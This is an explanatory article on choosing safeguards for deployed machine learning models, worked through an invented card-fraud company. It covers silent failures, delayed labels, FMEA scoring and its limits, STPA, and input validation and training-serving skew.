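# Safety measures for deployed machine learning models after failure-mode analysis

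## What can go wrong with a deployed model, and what a safeguard does

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. To catch fraudulent card payments, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as refusing any large purchase from a new device. A learning algorithm instead takes several years of payments, each marked honest or fraudulent, and finds which combinations of amount, place, time and merchant tend to go with fraud. The result is a model, which is deployed once a company acts on its outputs in real cases. Its mistakes then start to lose people money or waste their time.

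A failure mode is a specific way in which part of a system can go wrong. Engineers have methods for listing and ranking failure modes, and the team must then decide which safeguard to build for each one. A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects, contains or repairs a failure. For a model already in service, the main safeguards are checks on incoming data, monitoring, handing difficult cases to a person or a simpler system, gradual release of new versions, and a way to return to an old version.

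### From data to predictions

In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match known answers as closely as possible. Engineers then test the model on examples they held back. In serving, the finished model takes in a new case and returns a prediction, while its internal numbers stay fixed. The pipeline is all the steps from collecting data through training to serving predictions.

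The running example is an invented payments company whose model scores 1,000,000 card payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. When a customer pays, the company's systems collect the raw facts (amount, merchant, country, the card's recent history), turn them into numerical inputs and pass these to the model, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The company refuses payments that score above a certain threshold. It finds out which payments were fraudulent about 45 days later, after cardholders have spotted charges they did not make and disputed them. The disputes then become labels, the correct answers used to train the next version of the model.

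Chapter 1 of O'Reilly's engineering handbook *Reliable Machine Learning* describes this cycle as a loop with no natural end. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) explains that the same records pass through the pipeline twice, first for a prediction and later as training data, so a corrupted field can do damage both times. Engineers normally check a retrained model on held-back data, but if the corruption reached those data too, the model still passes.

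*The Deployment Wall* (2026) restates a well-known finding by Sculley and colleagues that the model's own code makes up a small fraction of a real system. The rest is configuration, data collection and checking, serving machinery and monitoring. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood classified the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. They came more from the ordinary problems of running a job across many computers. Because the count covers only outages, it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

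### Failures that raise no alarm

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve large language models, separates loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure produces a signal that standard monitoring picks up, such as a crash, an error code or a timeout. In a silent failure, the system returns a success code and passes every health check, but the content it returns is wrong. According to the catalogue, silent failures are under-represented in issue trackers and postmortems (organisations' written accounts of incidents) because most deployments cannot detect them.

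Models are prone to failing silently because they do arithmetic on whatever numbers they receive and return a plausible score even when those numbers make no sense. Three hypothetical failures at the payments company illustrate this.

One supplier, a processor that forwards some merchants' payments, starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars. A $40 grocery bill arrives as 4,000. That is a positive number in the right field, so nothing crashes, and the model scores it as a $4,000 grocery bill.

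Over several months, fraudsters gradually move from a few large purchases to many small ones that look like other customers' purchases. Payments change little from one day to the next, but the model keeps scoring them by patterns that predict fraud less well each week.

Then the company releases a new version of the model that is worse for one group of merchants. Suppose the group accounts for 2% of payments and therefore about 20 frauds a day. The old version caught 14 of them and the new one catches 7. If the new version also catches ten more frauds a day among the other merchants, the total caught rises from 700 to 703, and the release looks like a small success. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating model errors as random for this reason. Its example is an obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently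 misses wheelchair users.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a program that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time. The company wants to know what share of the fraud the program catches, but it can only measure this after disputes come in. If the share fell overnight from 70% to 60%, another 100 fraudulent payments would go through each day, or 4,500 in the 45 days before disputes from the first bad day had come in.

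This kind of delay is normal in card fraud detection. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that cardholders must notice the misuse and then file a dispute with their bank. Card blocks can come sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a real fraud detection system and found that only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. The invented company learns of fraud later because it waits for disputes.

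Some labels never arrive. A refused payment cannot lead to a dispute, so the company does not learn whether it was honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from lateness. Labels that are merely late still give a correct estimate of past accuracy, but the estimate can be biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. If the cents error inflates amounts and pushes honest payments over the refusal threshold, the company turns away honest customers and no dispute records the mistake.

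The best figures on how often monitors miss real failures come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Some of the gap probably reflects immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), so making them more sensitive would not by itself have closed the gap.

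Many companies may not monitor their deployed models at all. A survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, found that most models in production went unmonitored. In their own later survey of 91 practitioners, 70% had met problems in running systems, though this figure is only a rough indication because respondents came through social media, direct messages and a paid panel. The result fits what Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, told an audience of reliability engineers, that model quality is hard to monitor and the public is often first to notice an incident. Even then, an incident can be hard to recognise. When users of the chatbot Claude began to report worse answers in August 2025, their reports were at first hard to tell from the usual complaints, according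 to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Having a metric doesn't guarantee that a failure will be detected either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites Pandey's study of seven failure modes in AI agents, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement windows while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

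In a well-documented case from finance, the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that a coding error at the credit bureau Equifax had sent inaccurate credit scores to lenders and others. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* traces the error to a code change on March 17, 2022 in the company's Online Model Server. Lenders and insurers set some of their prices by credit scores, and they can't tell that a score is wrong by looking at it. Equifax discovered the error before the end of March, partly fixed it on April 6 and finished on April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. About 4 million people who applied for credit in those weeks may have been affected, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported when a judge gave preliminary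 approval to a $100 million settlement.

### From listing failures to proposing remedies

Matt Hall, of the geoscience company Agile Scientific, wrote about this property of models in two posts on consecutive days in January 2021. Agile Scientific's *Functional but unsafe machine learning* compares machine learning with building aeroplanes and with cooking. A badly built aeroplane usually will not fly, so the fault is obvious, and a badly cooked supper tastes horrible but rarely hurts anyone. Hall considers a bad model worse than either because it appears to work and can do real harm. One of the post's examples is a model trained on rescaled readings that run from about –3 to +3 and then given a raw reading of 75 in service. This is training-serving skew, a difference between how a team prepares data for training and for service. The cents error is closely related.

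The next day's post, Agile Scientific's *Machine learning safety measures*, proposes five remedies: maintain the data pipeline instead of repeatedly repairing the data, teach scientists about machine learning, build software that warns of common mistakes, develop quality assurance that can detect doubtful projects, and apply good programming practices, such as testing and code review, to models. Hall later acted on the third idea with redflag, a software library introduced in Agile Scientific's *A machine learning safety net*.

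All five concern how people build models. Hall justifies this with the overly strong claim that nobody can make a bad model safe, so the only option is to make bad models rarer. *Planning for Mistakes* instead treats every model as an unreliable component whose next prediction may be wrong, and explains how to design the rest of the system so that a wrong prediction does little harm. The train in its example also has pressure sensors in the doors to avoid trapping a passenger the vision model has missed.

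The payments company needs both approaches. Good quality assurance might well catch the new version that is worse for one group of merchants, if the testers break down their results by group. It could not catch the supplier's switch to cents or the change in fraud tactics, because both happened after the team built the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes the general point that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. It also reports that practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring after release, so teams still have to work out much of the practice for themselves.

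### Prevent, detect, contain, repair

A rough formula separates the four jobs that a safeguard can do. The expected harm from a failure is about

H = p × n × h × (D + R)

where p is the probability that the failure reaches live decisions, n the number of cases it touches each day, h the average harm per case, D the number of days until somebody notices, and R the number of days from then until the fix. Preventing lowers p. Detecting shortens D. Containing lowers n or h, and repairing shortens R.

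Suppose the supplier that switched to cents carries 5% of payments, or 50,000 a day, and the error leads the company to wrongly refuse one in ten of them. If the team needs four days to notice the fault and one day to fix it, the company turns away 25,000 honest customers. Noticing within one day would cut that to 10,000, while halving the repair time would cut it only to 22,500. Repair took a larger share of the time at Equifax, where at least six of the twenty days before the partial fix came after the company had discovered the error. Better detection could not have eliminated those six days. The formula treats every day alike, which suits a sudden fault better than a slow change in tactics, and it doesn't account for irreversible harm.

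The measures for models in service fall under the four jobs as follows.

| Measure | Main job | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Prevent | Check each payment record against stated expectations before the model scores it |
| Shadow test | Prevent | Run a new version on live payments without acting on its scores |
| Monitoring for distribution shift | Detect | Compare the statistics of current payments with those of the training data |
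| Monitoring for loss of accuracy | Detect | Compare past scores with the disputes as they arrive |
| Abstention and fallback | Contain | Pass doubtful payments to a human reviewer or a simpler rule |
| Staged rollout | Contain | Give a new version a small share of payments (a canary release), then more if results are good |
| Rollback | Repair | Return to the last-known-good version, the latest one shown to work |

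The kinds of safeguard overlap. Input validation that rejects a batch of absurd amounts also detects the supplier's mistake, and a canary release both detects and limits trouble. A measure that works against one failure may not work against another. Rollback is the natural repair for a bad new version, but it doesn't fix the cents error, because the older model would receive the same wrong amounts.

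Other fields divide the work in similar ways. NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the headings Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, alongside two for governance and for understanding risks. An earlier scheme for machine learning, in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), borrowed four strategies from safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves (margins against uncertainty), safe fail and procedural safeguards. It has no separate heading for detection. Omitting one may be reasonable for a bridge or a boiler, but when failures are silent, containment and repair often have to wait until someone notices.

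A large company may use nearly all of these measures at once. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes automatic checks on incoming data, shadow tests for over 75% of its critical online uses, releases that begin with a small share of traffic, continuous monitoring and automatic rollback. Uber reports that faults that once persisted for days are now found within hours, but it gives no figures to support this. The triggers it lists for automatic rollback are error rates, latency and processor load. If "error rates" means failed requests, as it usually does in such a list, a fraud model that had begun to miss half of the fraud at one group of merchants would set off none of these triggers.

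## Using failure mode and effects analysis to choose safeguards

The payments company's engineers don't have time to build safeguards against every failure they can think of. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering procedure for deciding how to spend their time. The US military documented it in 1949, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have used versions of it for decades.

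### From a list of failures to a ranking

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies FMEA to self-driving car cameras, divides the procedure into four stages. The team lists every known or potential failure mode, confirms the causes and effects of each, ranks them by risk, and acts on the highest-ranked ones.

The ranking usually comes from three scores between 1 and 10. Severity measures how bad the effects are, and occurrence how often the failure happens. The detection score runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, since a 10 means that the team has almost no chance of noticing the failure in time. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

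RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number ranges from 1 to 1,000. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024), which formalizes the method for medicine, labels each remedy as preventive or detective. A preventive remedy should lower the occurrence score, and a detective remedy should lower the detection score.

Two engineers will mean different things by a 7 unless the team writes down what each number stands for. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) assigns a severity of 9 or 10 to a safety problem and 7 or 8 to a fault that drives users to a competitor's product. The payments company needs its own scales. Suppose it defines an occurrence score of 4 as once every two years, 5 as once a year and 8 as in most months.

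The team starts with the supplier that switches from dollars to cents. The switch would cause the system to refuse 5,000 honest customers a day, so severity is 8. Suppliers rarely change a format without notice, so occurrence is 4. Nothing crashes and refused customers file no disputes, so detection is 9. The RPN is 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. A range check that raised an alarm when the supplier's typical payment jumped from $40 to $4,000 would cut the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 64.

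The team gives the slow change in fraud tactics a 7 for severity because missed fraud builds up over weeks. Fraudsters try something new in most months, so occurrence is 8. Disputes reveal the problem about 45 days late, so detection is 7. Having staff investigate a sample of recent payments every week would produce evidence sooner and cut the detection score to 4.

The new version that is worse for one group of merchants lets through seven more frauds a day in that group, so the team scores severity as 5. It expects a release like this about once a year and scores occurrence as 5. It scores detection as 8 because the total number of frauds caught goes up, which makes the failure hard to notice. Breaking down the test results by merchant group before release would cut the detection score to 3.

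| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Safeguard | New detection score | New RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fraud tactics | 7 | 8 | 7 | 392 | Weekly investigation of a sample | 4 | 224 |
| Amounts in cents | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 | Range check | 2 | 64 |
| New version worse for one group | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 | Test results by merchant group | 3 | 75 |

The change in tactics has the highest RPN but isn't necessarily the first failure to work on. The range check takes off 224 points for perhaps a day's programming, while the weekly investigations take off 168 and need staff for as long as the model is in service. An RPN ranks failures, so to choose between safeguards the team also has to know what each one would achieve and require.

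Published examples rely on much the same kind of judgement. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) scores a model that looks for lesions in cancer patients' scans. It has no details of the model's robustness, so it assumes the worst and assigns a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 10, for an RPN of 240. The paper accepts that scores based on data would be better, but robust data on how often such models fail are hard to obtain.

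### Torc's version for machine learning

Scoring is useful only if the right failures are on the list. Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, has published a list that other teams can start from. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's process FMEA, which examines the steps of a production process instead of the parts of the finished product. It treats the pipeline as the production process and the model as the product.

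Their pipeline has eleven steps. A team requests data, collects them, ingests them into one store, validates them and preprocesses them. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it, validates it again, and analyses feedback from its use. Each step has a list of potential failures and known remedies. For example, under "deploy model", poor monitoring can leave a loss of performance undetected, and the remedy is to log predictions and set alerts. Their open-source template puts all this in a table, with the usual columns for scores, recommended actions and the person responsible. It also includes guide words, such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", to help the team think of different ways a step can go wrong.

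All three failures at the payments company fit this scheme. The cents error belongs under data validation, where the authors warn of undetected anomalies. The change in fraud tactics belongs under feedback, where they recommend monitoring for drift. The bad release belongs under model analysis, where they warn against relying on a single metric. A team that worked through the list conscientiously would probably have anticipated all three.

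The template is more dependable for identifying failures than for choosing remedies. For incorrect scaling of data, Schmitt and colleagues recommend automating the creation of the model's inputs, but this would not prevent errors when a supplier changes its units. For delays in ingesting data, they recommend data quality checks, which don't make the data arrive sooner.

The 2025 paper was conceptual and left a demonstration on a real model for later work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), draws on applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before looking at the pipeline. It also adds a step for constructing the ground truth (the labels) or the reward signals used in some kinds of training. Finally, it introduces new criteria for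 severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning.

The ground-truth step fills a serious gap. The payments company gets its labels from cardholders' disputes, and none of the original eleven steps was devoted to how that process might go wrong.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Suppose a fault could make the payments company refuse every payment in the country. It has the maximum severity of 10, but it is very rare (2) and everyone would notice at once (2), so its RPN is 40. Another fault garbles merchants' names on the reviewers' screens. Its severity is only 2, but it happens about once a year (5) and takes a while to spot (5), so its RPN is 50. A team that fixed faults in order of RPN would fix the screens first.

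The arithmetic goes wrong because the scores only rank failures in order. A severity of 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a severity of 2, not five times. The occurrence scale in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* has the same problem. Rank 1 covers failures that happen at most once in 1,000,000 cases, and ranks 9 and 10 cover those that happen at least once in 20. Going from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the RPN by ten, while the frequency rises at least 50,000-fold.

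Small disagreements about the scores also matter more than they should. If each score for the cents error could be one point too high or too low, its RPN could range from 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 to 9 × 5 × 10 = 450, enough to move it from the bottom of the company's list to the top. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* has rules for settling such disputes, but they don't make the scores more accurate. When two members choose neighbouring categories, the team takes the average, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. When they are further apart, the team must agree on a score everyone can accept.

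An occurrence score can also hide bursts of failures. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile Big Data and Machine Learning Services* found that outage counts for individual root causes are often more extreme than the counts for all outages together. Twelve failures in a year would get the same score whether they were spread out or all happened in the week after a migration, though the burst might overwhelm the people on call.

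The simplest fix is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Under Mississippi State's criteria, only failures that affect safety and break government regulations get these scores, so the list should be short. The car industry went further in 2019, when its American and German associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table converts the three scores into a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity.

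Some researchers have tried to remove human judgement from scoring by using machine learning. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several attempts, including a model that learned from the operating history of industrial equipment and predicted faults with about 95% accuracy. In another, researchers trained a neural network to predict RPNs for food supply chains. Better fault predictions could improve the occurrence score. Predicting the RPN itself is less useful, because the network learns to reproduce a number that was already flawed.

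If a company can estimate real quantities even roughly, it should use those estimates instead of ranks. The cents error turns away 25,000 honest customers once every two years, or an average of 12,500 a year. If each costs the company $10 in lost business, the annual cost is $125,000. The bad release happens once a year and lets through seven extra frauds a day. If it goes unnoticed for 90 days and each fraud costs $100, the annual cost is $63,000. A range check that caught the cents error almost at once would limit it to the day needed for the repair, reducing its annual cost to $25,000. A manager can weigh that saving of $100,000 a year against a day's programming, but can't do the same with 224 points. The estimates may be badly wrong, but the company can check them against what happens later.

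### How much of what goes wrong is on the list

Improving the risk calculation doesn't help with a failure that nobody listed. Records of real incidents give some idea of which failures a team is likely to leave out.

The Google study by Papasian and Underwood appeared in 2020 and covers almost 15 years of outages, so it is now dated. They classified each outage by whether it involved machine learning and, separately, by whether it came from spreading work across many computers. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Stanford, 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical examples were a scheduler running jobs wrongly and a program joining data from different sources incorrectly. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, another account from Google, McGlohon puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share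 inherent to distributed systems at 40%. The 30% figure is lower than the 37.5% implied by the lecture notes (36 of 96), perhaps because some outages were hard to classify.

The two 2025 studies of Microsoft's AI services support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues, cited earlier on missed alarms, also traced the causes of high-severity incidents in generative AI services. Two of them labelled incidents independently and agreed almost perfectly. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the incidents, configuration 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' misuse of the service 14.1% and operators' errors 12.7%. None of these categories is for a model that has learned the wrong thing. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of incidents, but even a faulty graphics processor could cause it by producing gibberish.

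Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs large language models.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Requests timing out |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates |
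| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers on requests |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Trouble during the release of changes |

Only about a fifth of the configuration failures, or five incidents in three months, involved invalid model output. Automatic alarms caught about 74% of all incidents before customers reported them.

Of the 37 potential failures that Torc's 2025 paper lists in its text, 28 concern data, training and testing, and only nine concern deploying the model or learning from its use. A team that relied on this list alone would spend most of its time on how the model learns and might hardly discuss timeouts or expired passwords. The payments company would do better to start with its own incident records, then use a list like Torc's to add what they lack.

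The records especially underrepresent silent failures. About 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied returned error code 500, the standard signal of a server failure. This bias partly explains the low share of machine learning failures in all three studies, so that share is a poor reason to leave these failures off the list.

None of the three studies compared incidents with an FMEA that a team had drawn up beforehand, so they can't show what share of failures the method foresees. They also can't show how many incidents had several causes. When more than one cause applied, Ranganathan and colleagues kept only the one that appeared first in the incident's summary, and Chen and colleagues kept only the most prominent. This matters because the main theoretical objection to FMEA is about combinations of causes.

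### When every part works as specified

An FMEA starts with a failure in one part or step and traces its consequences up to the system as a whole. Critics in system safety, especially Nancy Leveson of MIT, argue that this misses a large class of accidents in which every component does what its designers specified and the harm comes from how the components interact.

The cents error is arguably such a case. The supplier's system correctly sends amounts in cents, as its new documentation states, and the company's system correctly reads the number it receives. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture 5 Failures* describes a general class of such failures, where two services interpret the same thing differently and no single system contains the root cause. Some of these failures also appear in the incident records. McGlohon lists unexpected interactions between systems among the usual causes of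 trouble at Google, and 6.3% of the incidents in Chen and colleagues' study came from bugs that engineers could fix only by changing several services.

A worse failure can come from how the company labels payments as honest. It adopts a common rule, also given in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, that a payment is presumed legitimate if no dispute arrives within the allowed time. Refused payments never lead to disputes, so if the labelling program applies the rule to them too, all the fraud that the model stopped goes into the next training set marked as honest. The model was catching 700 of 1,000 frauds a day, so 70% of the examples of fraud now carry the wrong label, and the next version learns to let such payments through. This happens even though the refusals were correct, the labelling program followed its specification and the training algorithm fitted the data it was given.

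Machine learning makes such problems harder to find by examining individual parts. Zeller of Siemens notes in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that engineers specify these systems by example and can't easily divide them into functional blocks that people understand. Murphy and Underwood add in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that companies often run several models at once, and these models can influence one another.

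Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. An analysis has four steps.

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent and which system states, called hazards, could lead to them. For the payments company, one loss is money stolen from cardholders, and the hazard is that a thief can keep using a card.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The model and its threshold control payments, the fraud team controls the threshold, and the retraining program controls which model is in service. Each controller sends commands down and gets feedback from below, but it may be acting on an outdated or wrong picture of the situation.

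The team then asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, shown here for a system that blocks a card after several high scores.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A stolen card stays active |
| The controller gives it when it should not | An honest customer loses the use of a card because amounts arrived in cents |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The block takes effect after the thief has reached the card's limit |
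| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The system lifts the block while the thief still has the card number |

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could occur, including cases where nothing is broken. This step is STPA's main advantage over FMEA. For the retraining program, the unsafe command is to put a worse model into service. The team asks what feedback the program relies on to distinguish good models from bad ones and finds that refused payments produce none, which reveals the labelling problem.

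Researchers have tried both methods on machine learning. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Salay and colleagues that applied FMEA to a classifier for automated driving, and a 2024 study by Murphy that applied STPA to a chatbot. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues used the two together to look for social and ethical risks in a case study of text-to-image models and their use in making art. Both methods found some, although neither was designed for that purpose. This is good evidence that the methods can be applied to machine learning, but one case study can't show which finds more of the failures that later happen.

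*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, argues that machine learning has some unique faults, such as errors in the training set, but no unique failure modes. Like other software, a model fails by giving an incorrect output for some input, so the existing guidance on failure analysis still applies. This is true but not very helpful to the payments company, because all three of its original failures would be classed as "incorrect score" and each needs a different safeguard.

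Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025) included audience questions about the method's limits. Asked about "unknown unknowns", Torc's speakers said that FMEA won't catch every one, but that going through the pipeline step by step helps a group of experts think of things they would otherwise miss. They also said that it doesn't replace a hazard analysis of the whole system. FMEA works from the bottom up, so its severity scores have to come from that higher-level analysis. But they said FMEA is more likely to find the specific cause of a problem in the pipeline. A broad analysis of a vehicle's hazards may end with the advice to improve the training data, when the data were fine and the people labelling them had repeatedly made the same mistake.

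The reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the objection. If FMEA depends on another method to identify which harms matter, a team that does only an FMEA is taking a risk. Torc added a Step Zero in 2026, which suggests that it came to agree. STPA also has a weakness, because it produces a long, unranked list of unsafe commands and scenarios, so a team with limited time still has to decide what to fix first.

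The payments company can use STPA to look for failures and then add them to its FMEA. The labelling problem would get an 8 for severity, since the next model would let through much of the fraud that the old one stopped. If the company retrains every month, occurrence is also 8. Tests before release wouldn't reveal the problem because they use the same wrong labels, but disputes would start to show it about 45 days later. Detection is therefore 7, as it was for the change in tactics. The RPN is 448, higher than that of any failure on the original list. The company can fix the problem by leaving refused payments out of the training data unless somebody has found out whether they were honest.

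## Checking inputs before the model uses them

Input validation compares incoming data with stated expectations. The payments company's engineers might write down that every payment has an amount, that the amount is in dollars and that it is greater than zero. This list is called a schema, and a program checks each record against it before the model produces a score. Detecting a distribution shift instead involves comparing two sets of data, such as this week's payments and the training set, without deciding beforehand what either should look like. A payment of –$40 fails validation even if the training set contains many like it. If customers gradually move from large purchases to small ones, the data shift, but every record still meets the schema.

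Validation overlaps with statistical checks when engineers base an expectation on past data, such as a normal range for a supplier's payments. This still counts as validation, because somebody has chosen the limits and can defend or change them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, makes a similar distinction, listing checks against predefined rules separately from statistical tests and measures of the distance between distributions.

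### A schema for the payment model

A useful schema has expectations at several levels, from individual fields to the agreement between training and live data. This is a short example for the payments company.

| Level | Expectation | Does it catch the cents error? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and presence | The amount is a number and never blank; the currency is on the company's list | No, because 4,000 is a number |
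| Range and units | The amount is in dollars, above 0 and at most 50,000 | Only for payments that were really above $500 |
| Relations between fields | A refund is no larger than the original purchase | Only for refunds of purchases made before the switch |
| Whole batch | The median of each supplier's last 20 payments is between $4 and $400 | Yes, usually within a minute |
| Training and serving | Inputs recalculated with the training code match the ones the model received | No, because both start from the same wrong amount |

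If the supplier sends amounts in cents instead of dollars, a $50 payment arrives as 5,000. The company can't reject that amount, because customers do sometimes spend $5,000 on a sofa or a flight. The upper limit of 50,000 catches only payments that were really above $500. If those make up 1% of the supplier's 50,000 daily payments, the limit stops 500 of them and lets the other 49,500 payments through.

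The supplier's median payment has risen a hundredfold, which is hard to explain innocently. The range check in the team's failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) therefore looks at a supplier's median payment instead of single amounts.

The check also has to run separately for each supplier. This supplier accounts for only 5% of payments. Even if all its amounts jumped above the company-wide median, the new median would be the amount that 52.6% of the other payments fall below (0.5 ÷ 0.95). It might move from $40 to $42, which is too small a change for anyone to raise an alarm.

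Twenty payments are enough for the check because the error is so large. The supplier sends about 35 a minute, so twenty arrive in roughly 35 seconds. At the earlier rate of one wrong refusal in ten, the company turns away two honest customers in that time. If 2% of normal payments exceed $400 and payments are independent, the probability that at least ten out of twenty do so is less than two in a trillion. But payments aren't independent, and an airline's sale on flights could easily produce twenty large ones in a row. Using 200 payments would make such false alarms rarer but delay detection to about six minutes.

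Where a check runs in the pipeline also affects what it can detect. Many pipelines fill in missing values with a default, such as zero or the average, so a check for missing values that runs after this step will not find any.

The company must also decide what happens when a check fails. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering, built and tested on simulated payments. The system gives each check one of three tags, which determines whether a failure stops the pipeline, sends the data to quarantine or only produces a warning. Quarantine works well for training data, which can wait for an engineer. Live payments need a decision while the customer is at the till, so the company needs another way to make it, such as a simpler rule.

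### When training and serving disagree

Training-serving skew often begins with two pieces of code that should calculate the model's inputs in the same way, one from historical records and the other from live payments in a few milliseconds. If the training code counts a card's payments over the past 24 hours and the live code counts them since midnight, the model gets a count that covers a different period from the one it was trained on. At one in the morning, that count will nearly always be too low. It will also pass any sensible range check, since many cards really have made no payments that day.

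The company can look for skew by saving the inputs the model received, recalculating them later with the training code and comparing the two sets. It can also try to prevent skew. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends using the same code to calculate inputs for training and for live use, often through a feature store, a shared service that calculates and stores a model's inputs. The production system in *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) saves the input values it gives the model and trains later versions on them.

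Errors can still arise when programs share a definition, because software has to carry it out in different settings. In Abolfadl's system, each of the 29 inputs has one definition, which a compiler translates into separate programs for historical data, data streams and live scoring. One set of tests checks that the historical and live programs give equal values. Another replaces everything from a given payment onwards with different events and checks that no earlier value changes, since a live system wouldn't have had access to later events.

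These tests found three errors that had passed code review. An account's first payment was given a history of one previous payment instead of none. The live program confused payments an account had sent with payments it had received. It also counted payments made in the same millisecond as if they had come earlier. According to Abolfadl, all three errors would have made the model look better in evaluation than it was.

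Skew can also arise after the inputs, when engineers convert a finished model to another file format. Abolfadl converted one to ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, and compared the two versions on 303,129 simulated payments. The average score changed by only 0.000000074. But the threshold for an alert was just 0.000398, and the converted model added up its numbers with less precision. As a result, 774 decisions changed, and alerts rose from 6,458 to 7,232, or 12%. A model with a higher threshold might show no difference, so the 12% isn't a general estimate. After a conversion, engineers should compare decisions as well as scores.

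Training and serving inputs can match and still be wrong. The payments company could calculate every input with shared code, save the values it served and train the next model on them. After the supplier's switch to cents, the two sets of inputs would still match, but the new model would be trained on amounts 100 times too high, such as $4,000 for $40 of groceries.

### How Google's system builds a schema

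Engineers can write a schema by hand for thirty inputs, but not easily for thousands. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), which later papers usually cite as Breck and colleagues, describes the system Google built to help with this. Google has released a version of the system as TensorFlow Data Validation.

The system uses summary statistics from a first batch of data to propose a schema, which includes each input's type, whether it is always present and which values it can take. An engineer corrects and approves the schema, and the system compares every later batch with it. A mismatch can mean that the data are wrong or that the schema is out of date, and software can't generally tell which. So the system describes the mismatch and suggests a change to the schema, and the engineer either accepts the change or fixes the data. The team stores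 the schema alongside its code and keeps a record of who changed what.

At the payments company, the first batch might contain only payments in US and Canadian dollars. When euros appear, the system proposes adding them to the list of expected currencies. If the company has just started accepting payments from Ireland, the engineer approves the change.

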